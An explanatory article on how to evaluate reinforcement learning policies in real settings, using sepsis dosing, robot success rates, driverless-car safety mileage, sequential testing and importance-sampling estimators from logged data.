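# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents outside simulators, and what the results justify

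## What it means to evaluate a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, collects a numerical reward, and then faces the situation that results. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to collect more total reward. This training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the information available at that moment. Evaluating a policy means finding out how well it would perform if it were used.

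Zhang (2023) points out in *A New Challenge in Policy Evaluation* that evaluating a policy is simple in simulated settings such as Go or StarCraft II, where one can run the agent several times and average the outcomes. This is harder to do in hospitals, on roads and in factories. A trial there takes time and money, the result may arrive weeks later, and a poor policy can hurt people before anyone has counted enough failures to recognise the problem.

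### A dosing policy, term by term

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection goes wrong and causes life-threatening organ failure. In septic shock, its severe form, intravenous fluids alone can't maintain the patient's blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and clinicians still debate the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on hospital records to recommend doses of both. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem with the records of 19,275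 patients and shows what each term of the theory means in patient care.

The state is everything about the patient at a given time that affects what will happen next. No monitor captures all of it, so the agent receives an observation, here 47 features (demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results) that the researchers aggregated over four-hour intervals. When observations leave out part of the state, the system is partially observable, as almost every real system is. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives wear in a machine's joints and the mental state of someone using a recommender system as examples of unobserved parts of the state.

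A policy can make up for some of the missing state by using the patient's history as well as the latest readings. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the history so far and the current state. Full histories are unwieldy, so designers compress them, and how they do this can change the learned policy substantially. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state and learned a dosing policy. They then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on about 26% of treatment choices.

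An action is one of the options the agent can choose at each decision. Gottesman and colleagues divided each of the two treatments into five dose levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible combinations every four hours. The set of available actions also affects the result. When the same researchers let an agent decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other treatment to recommend for patients who needed extra care. The excess disappeared once the available actions included fluids and vasopressors.

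An episode is one complete run of decisions, in this case a patient's stay with up to 20 decisions. The reward is the number the agent tries to accumulate. Here it is zero until the last interval, then 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. Designers can choose other rewards. The 2025 OVISS study, which trained a policy to decide when to start the vasopressor vasopressin, subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for each reduction in the dose of another vasopressor, so 20 dose reductions would offset the penalty for one death before any discounting. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC'S of AI* that such small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for dying.

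Doctors follow a policy too, in the sense that they have some probability of giving each dose to a patient in a given condition, even though nobody has written the rule down. Their policy is called the behaviour policy because they made the decisions in the records. The target policy is the one being evaluated.

### Value, and whose value it is

The value of a policy π is the total reward it would collect per episode, on average:

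V(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]

R₁ is the reward after the first decision, H is the number of decisions in the episode, and E is the expectation, the average over all possible episodes, weighted by probability. Many researchers also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay.

A higher value for a sepsis policy does not by itself mean fewer deaths. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of patients died, the average stay was 13 intervals and the discount factor was 0.95. With a final reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the average final reward is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. Thirteen steps of discounting multiply this by about 0.51, so the doctors' own policy has a value of roughly 30. If every patient survived and stays were the same length, the value would be about 51. Discharging survivors sooner would also raise the value,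 because their reward would be discounted less.

The expectation must be taken over a specified population, because the probability of an episode depends on which patients arrive and in what condition, which actions the policy picks, and how patients respond. The policy determines only the actions. Arrivals and responses depend on the hospital and the period, including the case mix and standard of care, so the same policy can have a different value elsewhere or later. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Komorowski and colleagues' agent learned from 17,083 patients in the intensive-care units of Boston teaching hospitals between 2001 and 2012. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* describes a policy trained on patients in the United States, and the researchers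 state that they do not know whether it would perform similarly in a poorer country.

Even within one hospital, the population depends on how researchers define it. Murray and colleagues note that subtle changes in how researchers date the onset of sepsis have produced strikingly different groups of patients, with different outcomes. A claim about a policy's value is complete only if it specifies the people, the place and the period.

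### What a simulator supplies and the world does not

*Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as a software implementation of an environment in which interactions have no consequences. The program records transitions and rewards, but nothing physical happens. The experimenter can therefore do things that no real setting permits, such as running parallel copies of the environment, jumping to any state, or drawing several outcomes from the same state and action. The table compares five such conveniences with conditions on the sepsis ward.

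| A simulator supplies | On the ward | Error that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Resets to any starting point | Each patient passes through each moment once | Noise from unequal starting points; bias if one policy gets the easier patients |
| The true state | The record holds only some of what matters | Bias, if doctors acted on signs missing from the record |
| The reward at every step | Death or survival becomes known late | An answer to the wrong question, if blood pressure stands in for survival |
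| Unlimited episodes | Patients are few, and each bears a risk | Noise |
| Fixed dynamics | Patients, staff, drugs and equipment change | An answer to the wrong question: the policy's value under past conditions |

Noise is the scatter that comes from a small sample, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers in robotic manipulation typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, because someone has to reset the scene carefully and log the outcomes by hand. With 25 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two policies could easily be luck. With 2,500 trials, which are easy to run in simulation, the standard error falls to one point.

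Collecting more data does not remove bias, which is a systematic error in one direction. For example, sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often. If the records omit how sick they were, treatment looks harmful, and ten times as many records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Statisticians call the omitted variable a confounder.

An evaluation can also be precise and unbiased but measure the wrong outcome for the decision, and its statistics would not reveal the problem. For example, a policy that keeps blood pressure on target may not save lives. Gottesman and colleagues caution that such short-term goals need not correlate strongly with mortality.

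Some of the conveniences lost outside a simulator can be recovered, but with drawbacks. For instance, a robot can ask a person to put it back at the start. Vandergrift and colleagues object that this request is an ordinary action inside the environment, unlike a reset that the experimenter performs from outside.

### Where evidence about a policy comes from

An evaluator can run the target policy in the world and average the results, but every episode takes time and money and risks harm. Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's value from logs of the behaviour policy. It exposes nobody to the new policy, but it relies on assumptions that the evaluator cannot verify from the logs alone. The evaluator can also test the policy in a substitute environment, such as a simulator or a laboratory mock-up, but this takes effort to build, and it remains uncertain how closely it resembles the real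 environment.

Zhang regards the first route as the standard for the others because a plain average over real runs is unbiased. Zhang argues that building a faithful simulator is often harder than solving the original problem, and that methods that work from logs rarely come with guarantees of accuracy without restrictive assumptions. Many of these methods also need fresh runs to choose between candidate models, which defeats part of their purpose. Zhang proposes using logs to reduce the number of real runs while keeping the average unbiased. This suits settings where some real runs are acceptable, but it offers little to a hospital that wants evidence before using the policy on any patient.

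Clinical researchers evaluate policies on logged data, usually because they have no simulator. This was the case in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which compared its policy with physicians' recorded decisions and reweighted the recorded rewards by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices, a technique known as importance weighting.

It matters how a result was produced. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the value of their agent's treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the agent's. Both findings concern patients whom doctors treated. OVISS projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) if its policy had guided the treatment of more than 14,000 patients, but the study reports no prospective use. Murray and colleagues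 compared this with randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, in which the pooled relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The comparison is loose because the trials tested whether to give the drugs, while OVISS concerned when to start one. Even so, as Murray and colleagues note, finding a larger benefit in records than in experiments is a reason for caution.

### What an average conceals

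Suppose that patients fall into ten groups of equal size. One policy leads to 21% mortality in every group, and another leads to 20% in nine groups and 30% in the tenth. Average mortality is the same, but a hospital that treats mainly the tenth group would have lower mortality with the first policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues similarly note that a factory needs a controller that works on every robot. They recommend reporting results separately for each group of users or machines, together with a measure of the worst part of the distribution of returns (a return is the total reward of one episode).

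An average doesn't show how much performance varies between episodes or between training runs. The same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next, and the same learning algorithm can produce different policies when researchers train it again, as the clustering experiment showed. Someone deploying one finished policy cares mostly about variation between episodes, but someone who plans to retrain it every month needs to know about both.

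The choice of what to evaluate matters more when a policy keeps learning during deployment. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learning curve in which performance rises and then falls. The experiment is a success if the goal is only a good policy for the simulator, since the best version can be saved and the decline ignored. But for an agent that must learn while deployed, the same curve is a failure because every reward along the way counts. Papers that report only the best return found during training don't show whether performance later declined.

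Rare but serious failures barely change an average. On the sepsis scale, a dosing error that kills one patient in a thousand who would otherwise have lived lowers the mean by 0.2 points before discounting, far less than the noise in most studies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore propose counting violations of each safety constraint separately. They note that this is difficult in practice because violations are likely to be very rare in a system's logs, and operators often take the constraints for granted and never specify them.

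### Nine challenges and a lag in testing

These measures come from an attempt to explain why reinforcement learning, so successful in games, had spread slowly elsewhere. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues blamed the gap between experimental set-ups and real systems, and divided it into nine challenges:

- training from the fixed logs of an existing behaviour policy;
- learning on the real system from limited samples;
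- state and action spaces that are continuous and have many dimensions;
- safety constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, violate;
- partial observability, which may look like randomness or like gradual change, as when a pump loses efficiency;
- reward functions that are unspecified, sensitive to risk or made up of several objectives;
- operators who want explanations of what a policy does;
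- the need to compute each action at the speed of the system;
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

Most of the challenges on the list concern learning, but several make evaluation just as difficult. An evaluator also has few samples, sees only part of the state and has to wait for the reward. A longer follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), built test environments for every challenge except explanation and used them to train agents with two leading algorithms. When the researchers combined several challenges, the agents failed quickly, even under mild settings. The environments were simulations, so the result shows that the challenges are serious but not how any agent would perform on a real machine.

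Later surveys found many new methods but much less field testing. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) reviewed remedies for individual challenges and found that most studies used the same few simulators, left real-world tests to future work and ignored what happens after deployment. It also found exceptions. In two of them, the task itself provided something that a simulator would otherwise have supplied. Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, a task for which millions of users supply data. Google's Loon project used it to keep balloons in position, a task in which the agent's actions do not alter the winds.

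Later work describes much the same situation. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gym4ReaL* that benchmarks still favour fully observable environments that do not change, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that researchers working on connected devices seldom check simulated results in operation. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that had trained policies on existing records, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Forty-five evaluated the policy on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment, and three tested the policy in a prospective trial with people.

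## Running the policy in the world and counting outcomes

The simplest evaluation is to run the policy under the conditions it will meet in use and count how often it succeeds. Outside a simulator, though, evaluators can run only a few trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the usual number for robot manipulation at 10 to 60 per setting. The number is small because evaluators have to reset the scene and large policies take time to compute their actions.

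Much of the work on getting the most information from so few trials comes from robotics, where many policies learn by copying human demonstrations rather than from reward. But Snyder and colleagues note that the same evaluation methods apply to any policy whose episodes end in success or failure.

### What a success rate is worth

Suppose a policy succeeds with the same unknown probability p in every episode, and the episodes are independent. The number of successes in n episodes then follows the binomial distribution. The observed success rate is an unbiased estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 63 successes in 70 episodes, the observed rate is 90% and the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 83% to 97%.

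This approximation works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. A policy that succeeds in all of ten trials would get a standard error of zero, even though ten trials leave its true success rate uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the success rate at which a policy would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as the one observed, and its upper limit is the rate at which a policy would have a 2.5% chance of doing no better than the one observed.

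An NVIDIA post introducing its RoboLab benchmark shows how the number of trials affects the uncertainty around an observed success rate of 90%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 trials and narrows to 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030. Nine successes in ten trials give a much wider interval, 55.5% to 99.7%.

Comparing two policies takes more trials still, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual approximation for the number of trials of each policy is

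n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal policies. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, so about 200 trials of each policy. Distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 680 trials of each. With 25 trials of each, an evaluator has about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90%.

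Readers of robotics papers often can't do these calculations themselves. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

### Failures too rare to count

A different calculation applies when the evaluator has seen no failures at all. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

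(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. In the sepsis example, ruling out a dosing error that kills one patient in a thousand would take about 3,000 stays without such a death. Reviewers would also have to distinguish a death caused by the error from the deaths of the one in five patients who die anyway.

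*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

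Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. They would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, with only about a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed when some failures occur.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
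| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Driving the 11 billion miles in the last row would take 100 cars about 500 years, and if the cars were only 5% safer than people, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The estimates are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, though people under-report crashes and injuries and the human death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They recommended adding simulation, scenario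 tests and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would still remain.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends the argument and states its main assumption, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate. He was replying to Derek Jones, who had asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace they would reach 275 million in just over five months. Jones is right that a larger fleet would take fewer years, but the required mileage stays the same. Putting 100,000 cars on the road is also a deployment, so the public would bear the risk before the test had measured it. And if the developer changes the software during those months, the miles driven with the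 old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Engineers had met the same problem in software long before. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which are typically required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years if one copy were tested and 114 years if 10,000 were, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

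Butler and Finelli also considered whether the reliability of a program's final version could be predicted by extending the trend in its failure rate as developers fix faults. They fitted such a trend to data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. To reach the target, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

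Faster testing helps only where the system makes few decisions and the tester can run each one much faster than in use. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can check each in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. A sepsis policy also makes a decision only once every four hours, but nobody can speed up a patient's response. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

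### Why trials carry less information than their number suggests

The calculations so far assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of use, which is seldom true of real trials. If a robot's camera is slightly out of position all morning, or its gripper is worn, every trial in that session shares the fault. If trials come in sessions of m, and the outcomes within a session have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of trials divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, 100 trials in five sessions of 20, with a correlation of only 0.1, provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. The same problem affects the 3/n rule, since a hundred runs without a failure on one well-adjusted robot are weak evidence about the next robot.

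Resets are imperfect, so objects end up in slightly different places, and the light and calibration change over time. If a team tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, these changes show up as a difference between the policies. More trials on the same schedule won't remove that bias, but alternating the policies will. Running both policies from the same starting position also reduces noise, because a hard position is hard for both. In the comparison of 80% with 90% success, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired outcomes would cut the trials needed per policy from about 200 to about 100.

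The measured success rate also depends on the starting conditions. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that their robot policy's scores depended more on where an object lay on the table than on the camera positions or table heights they tried. A researcher who always puts the object within easy reach measures the success rate only for easy placements. The interval around that rate may be narrow and correctly calculated, but it describes different episodes from the ones the user will meet.

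Evaluators can also favour one policy unintentionally. Someone who knows which policy is running may place the object a little more conveniently for it, give it a few more seconds before stopping the trial, or count a doubtful grasp as a success. Medical researchers deal with this by blinding, which means hiding from the assessor which treatment a patient received, and blinding works equally well in robot trials.

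### Blind comparisons across seven universities

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) built blinding and pairing into a shared system for testing general-purpose robot policies. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only the network addresses of the machines running them. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction for the robot, and ran the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated a preference and explained it. Before a new policy entered the pool, a trained evaluator tested it, ready to intervene if it was about to damage the robot.

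To turn preferences into a ranking, RoboArena starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The standard model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. But two policies can look equal only because the task was too hard for both, and a specialised policy may win on its own kind of task and lose elsewhere. Atreya and colleagues added parameters for the difficulty of each type of task and for how well each policy suits it. They infer the task types from the preferences alone when fitting the model.

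RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. They also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all, and the researchers ranked the policies by average progress across these runs to get a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. Random subsets of the data gave good rankings after about 100 comparisons, which take no more work than the conventional evaluation.

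The reference favours RoboArena somewhat because it comes from the same scenes and tasks as RoboArena's comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used its own. The result is still good evidence that a ranking from a few fixed scenes may not hold across many varied ones. Atreya and colleagues note that they tested only one type of robot and did not study evaluators who deliberately give misleading scores. They also note that the effect of one condition, such as the camera angle, is hard to isolate because evaluators choose their own scenes.

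A more basic limit for someone deciding whether to deploy is that a ranking shows which policy is best, but even the best of seven may still fail too often to be useful. The ranking also comes without an error rate. *AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a statistical procedure for ranking several policies, argues that RoboArena's method doesn't guarantee a correct order and can often get it wrong in practice.

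Guarantees require more trials, however. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the simplest way to keep the chance of any false claim below 5% is to test each pair at the 0.24% significance level. At that level, telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 375 trials of each instead of 200. *AnyRank* points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies, so such corrections can leave a test with little power.

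### Choosing which conditions to test

A policy's user may want to know where it fails as well as how often. Liao and colleagues tried to map where a policy fails with as few trials as possible. They adapted π₀, a pretrained robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, to three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height and the camera position.

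To obtain a ground truth, the researchers first ran the policy in every configuration the arm could reach. This took 804 trials for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, 2,331 in total, at about a minute each. They then tested how well a method limited to 100 trials could reproduce the full map of scores. The method starts with 30 randomly chosen configurations and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in every configuration and the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses that uncertainty to choose the configuration whose result should be most informative, runs the policy there, adds the result to the data, and repeats.

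With a budget of 100, this active choice typically matched the best accuracy of random testing in 20 to 40 fewer trials. Its results also varied less between repetitions. Random testing was still a strong baseline, and a few active variants did no better.

The researchers tested the method by replay, drawing its "trials" from results they had already recorded instead of letting it direct a robot. They ran each configuration once and treated the policy's randomness as negligible, because its behaviour had looked consistent when they repeated configurations. They studied only one policy on one arm, with three factors. The replay also can't reproduce the effects of a problem that builds up over a live session, such as a loosening camera.

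Active choice favors configurations with uncertain outcomes, so the success rate among its trials does not estimate the success rate in use, and the binomial interval no longer applies. The policy's value has to be estimated from the fitted model's predictions, weighted by how often each configuration occurs in use. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model, whereas an estimate from a simple random sample needs no model.

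### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

If one policy succeeds in 19 of its first 20 trials and the other in only 2, another 180 trials of each are unnecessary. But an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will too often claim a difference that doesn't exist. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, two equal policies will appear to differ about 14% of the time. Snyder and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when evaluators add trials after an inconclusive test, which they describe as common outside robotics.

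Sequential tests solve this by accounting for every check in advance. In STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, the evaluator first sets the acceptable rate of false claims and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses each policy's success count and the number of trials so far to decide whether to declare one policy better or run another pair. The researchers compute the boundaries between these decisions beforehand, so that the total probability of a false claim over all the checks stays within the chosen limit, whatever success rate the two policies share. If the trials run out before either policy is declared better, the evaluator makes no claim.

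STEP, a sequential test, needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods, with the largest reductions in the hardest comparisons. Distinguishing two policies of almost equal quality still takes many trials, and in these cases the test often ends without a decision. The guarantee also requires that starting conditions be independent draws from the same distribution. A sequential test does not correct for a camera that slips halfway through the evaluation, and if the test stops early, all the trials may come from a single session.

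STEP records only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial credit, so a robot that grasps an object and then drops it scores more than one that never reaches it. On results from real robots and a simulator, sequential tests needed far fewer trials than fixed-size ones, and partial credit could reduce the number further. But a policy with higher average progress can still finish the task less often, so someone who needs the object delivered should also check the completion rate.

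### Picking a version to deploy

All these methods assume that the evaluator has a few finished policies to test. Before that stage, developers usually have to choose among checkpoints, the versions of the policy saved during training. The REAL-I challenge, a competition at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, shows how hard this choice is with few real trials. Teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid robot using only data from the organisers. They competed first in simulation, then on real robots, and finally on site at the conference.

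Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Better Train VLAs* that teams could test on a real robot only a few times a day, so comparing all their checkpoints that way was impractical. The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, chose the checkpoint that best predicted the human operator's next movements in demonstrations kept out of training. This helped the team notice when a policy was starting to memorise its training data. But such a score compares single predictions with recorded movements, so it can't show how small errors add up once the robot acts on its own predictions, or whether the robot recovers from a failed grasp. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying the checkpoint that will perform best on the real robot "remains an open problem".

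The runner-up, RCL-Lab, used the last checkpoint from each training run. It finished with 69.1 points out of 100, against 71.0 for NUS-CLEAR. In the on-site final the two teams were 1.3 points apart, less than the 2.5 points for turning over a single metal part, so the result is weak evidence about which way of choosing a checkpoint is better.

Simulation scores were a poor guide to results in the final. Youth2Real had the highest simulation score, 18.8 out of 20, but earned 17.6 of the 50 points available on site, the fewest of the six teams in the published results. Deeptouch.ai had the lowest simulation score of the six, 7.3, and the third-highest score on site, 30.8. The simulated tasks differed from the physical ones and teams retrained between stages, so these reversals do not cleanly measure how well simulation predicts real-world performance.

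NUS-CLEAR made a more direct comparison in the final, between the checkpoint from the previous stage and versions the team had trained further on about a hundred demonstrations from the new site. The earlier checkpoint did substantially worse. The final used the same tasks and type of robot as the previous stage, and the organisers introduced no deliberate changes, but the lighting, table layout and calibration inevitably differed.

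## Estimating a policy's value from logged decisions

No hospital can run thousands of trials of an untested dosing policy, but many have records of tens of thousands of past patients. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well the untested policy, called the target policy, would have done. But each record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor gave. An evaluator can give extra weight to patients whose doctors treated them as the target policy would have, or train a model on all the records to predict what the target policy would achieve.

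### Importance sampling

Suppose doctors randomly give drug B to 20% of patients and drug A to the rest, and the target policy always gives B. Of 100 patients, 20 receive B and 15 of those survive. Each patient who received B stands in for five, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and patients who received A get a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate under the target policy is 15 × 5 / 100 = 75%. If doctors give B less often to sicker patients, the sicker patients who receive B get larger weights, which corrects for their being underrepresented in that group.

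For an episode with several decisions, the importance weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / β(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. If episode i has weight wᵢ and total reward Gᵢ, the estimate from n episodes is

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / n

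The probability of an episode also depends on how the patient responds to each dose. A given patient's response to a given dose doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel and the evaluator doesn't need a model of the illness. The estimate is unbiased if the evaluator knows β, if doctors sometimes take each action the target policy would take, and if the recorded state leaves out no confounder.

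An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. If 28 of the 100 patients happen to receive B and 21 survive, the formula gives 21 × 5 / 100, a survival rate of 105%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which gives 105/140 = 75%. This introduces some bias in small samples, but *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that it typically lowers the variance. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, so it looks plausible even when it is unreliable. If only one patient has a non-zero weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

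Per-decision importance sampling also reduces the noise. A reward can't depend on actions taken after it, so the method multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps in diabetes care, for example, where a policy could earn a reward every time a patient's glucose is in range. It doesn't change the plain estimator in the sepsis problem, because the only reward comes at the end and is still multiplied by every ratio.

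The probabilities β are often unknown. An online shop can log how likely its software was to choose each item, as *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose a different dose. Evaluators then have to estimate these probabilities with a model, and its errors affect every weight. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) measured the effect for single decisions about whether to treat someone, using logs built so that no true weight could exceed 50. When estimated probabilities replaced the exact ones, the share of test settings in which importance sampling failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The errors multiply when each episode contains many decisions.

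### The horizon problem

Suppose each decision has two possible actions, the behaviour policy picks one at random, and the target policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The logged action matches the target policy's action at a single decision with probability 1/2. An episode of 13 decisions, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, matches throughout with probability 1/2¹³ = 1/8,192. Their 19,275 patients would therefore yield about two usable episodes, each with a weight of 8,192. With 20 decisions per episode, the probability is about one in a million, and there is a 98% chance that none of the same number of patients would yield a match.

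Doctors don't choose at random, and a sensible target policy often selects the same actions they do. The table shows how many of the 19,275 episodes would match the target policy if doctors took its action with the same probability at every decision.

| Chance of agreement at each decision | Matching episodes, 13 decisions | Matching episodes, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 1,060 | 222 |
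| 90% | 4,899 | 2,343 |
| 95% | 9,895 | 6,910 |

Importance sampling therefore works best for policies that change current practice only slightly, which are also the policies that can improve on it least. Making the target policy partly random helps. If it takes its preferred action with probability 0.75 instead of 1, while the behaviour policy still picks at random, every episode gets a non-zero weight. The 19,275 episodes of 13 decisions then carry about as much information as 1,060 equally weighted ones, compared with two when the target policy is deterministic. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating partly random policies for this reason, and suggest showing doctors several options to choose from.

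The matching episodes also tend to be shorter, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which doctor and policy can disagree. In a test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six intervals.

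### Effective sample size

Counting the non-zero weights overstates how much information remains, since a few of those weights may be far larger than the others. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Four episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of four. If one weight is 10 and the other three are 1, it is 13²/103, or about 1.6. The formula comes from comparing the variance of a weighted average with that of a plain one, assuming outcomes vary equally across episodes.

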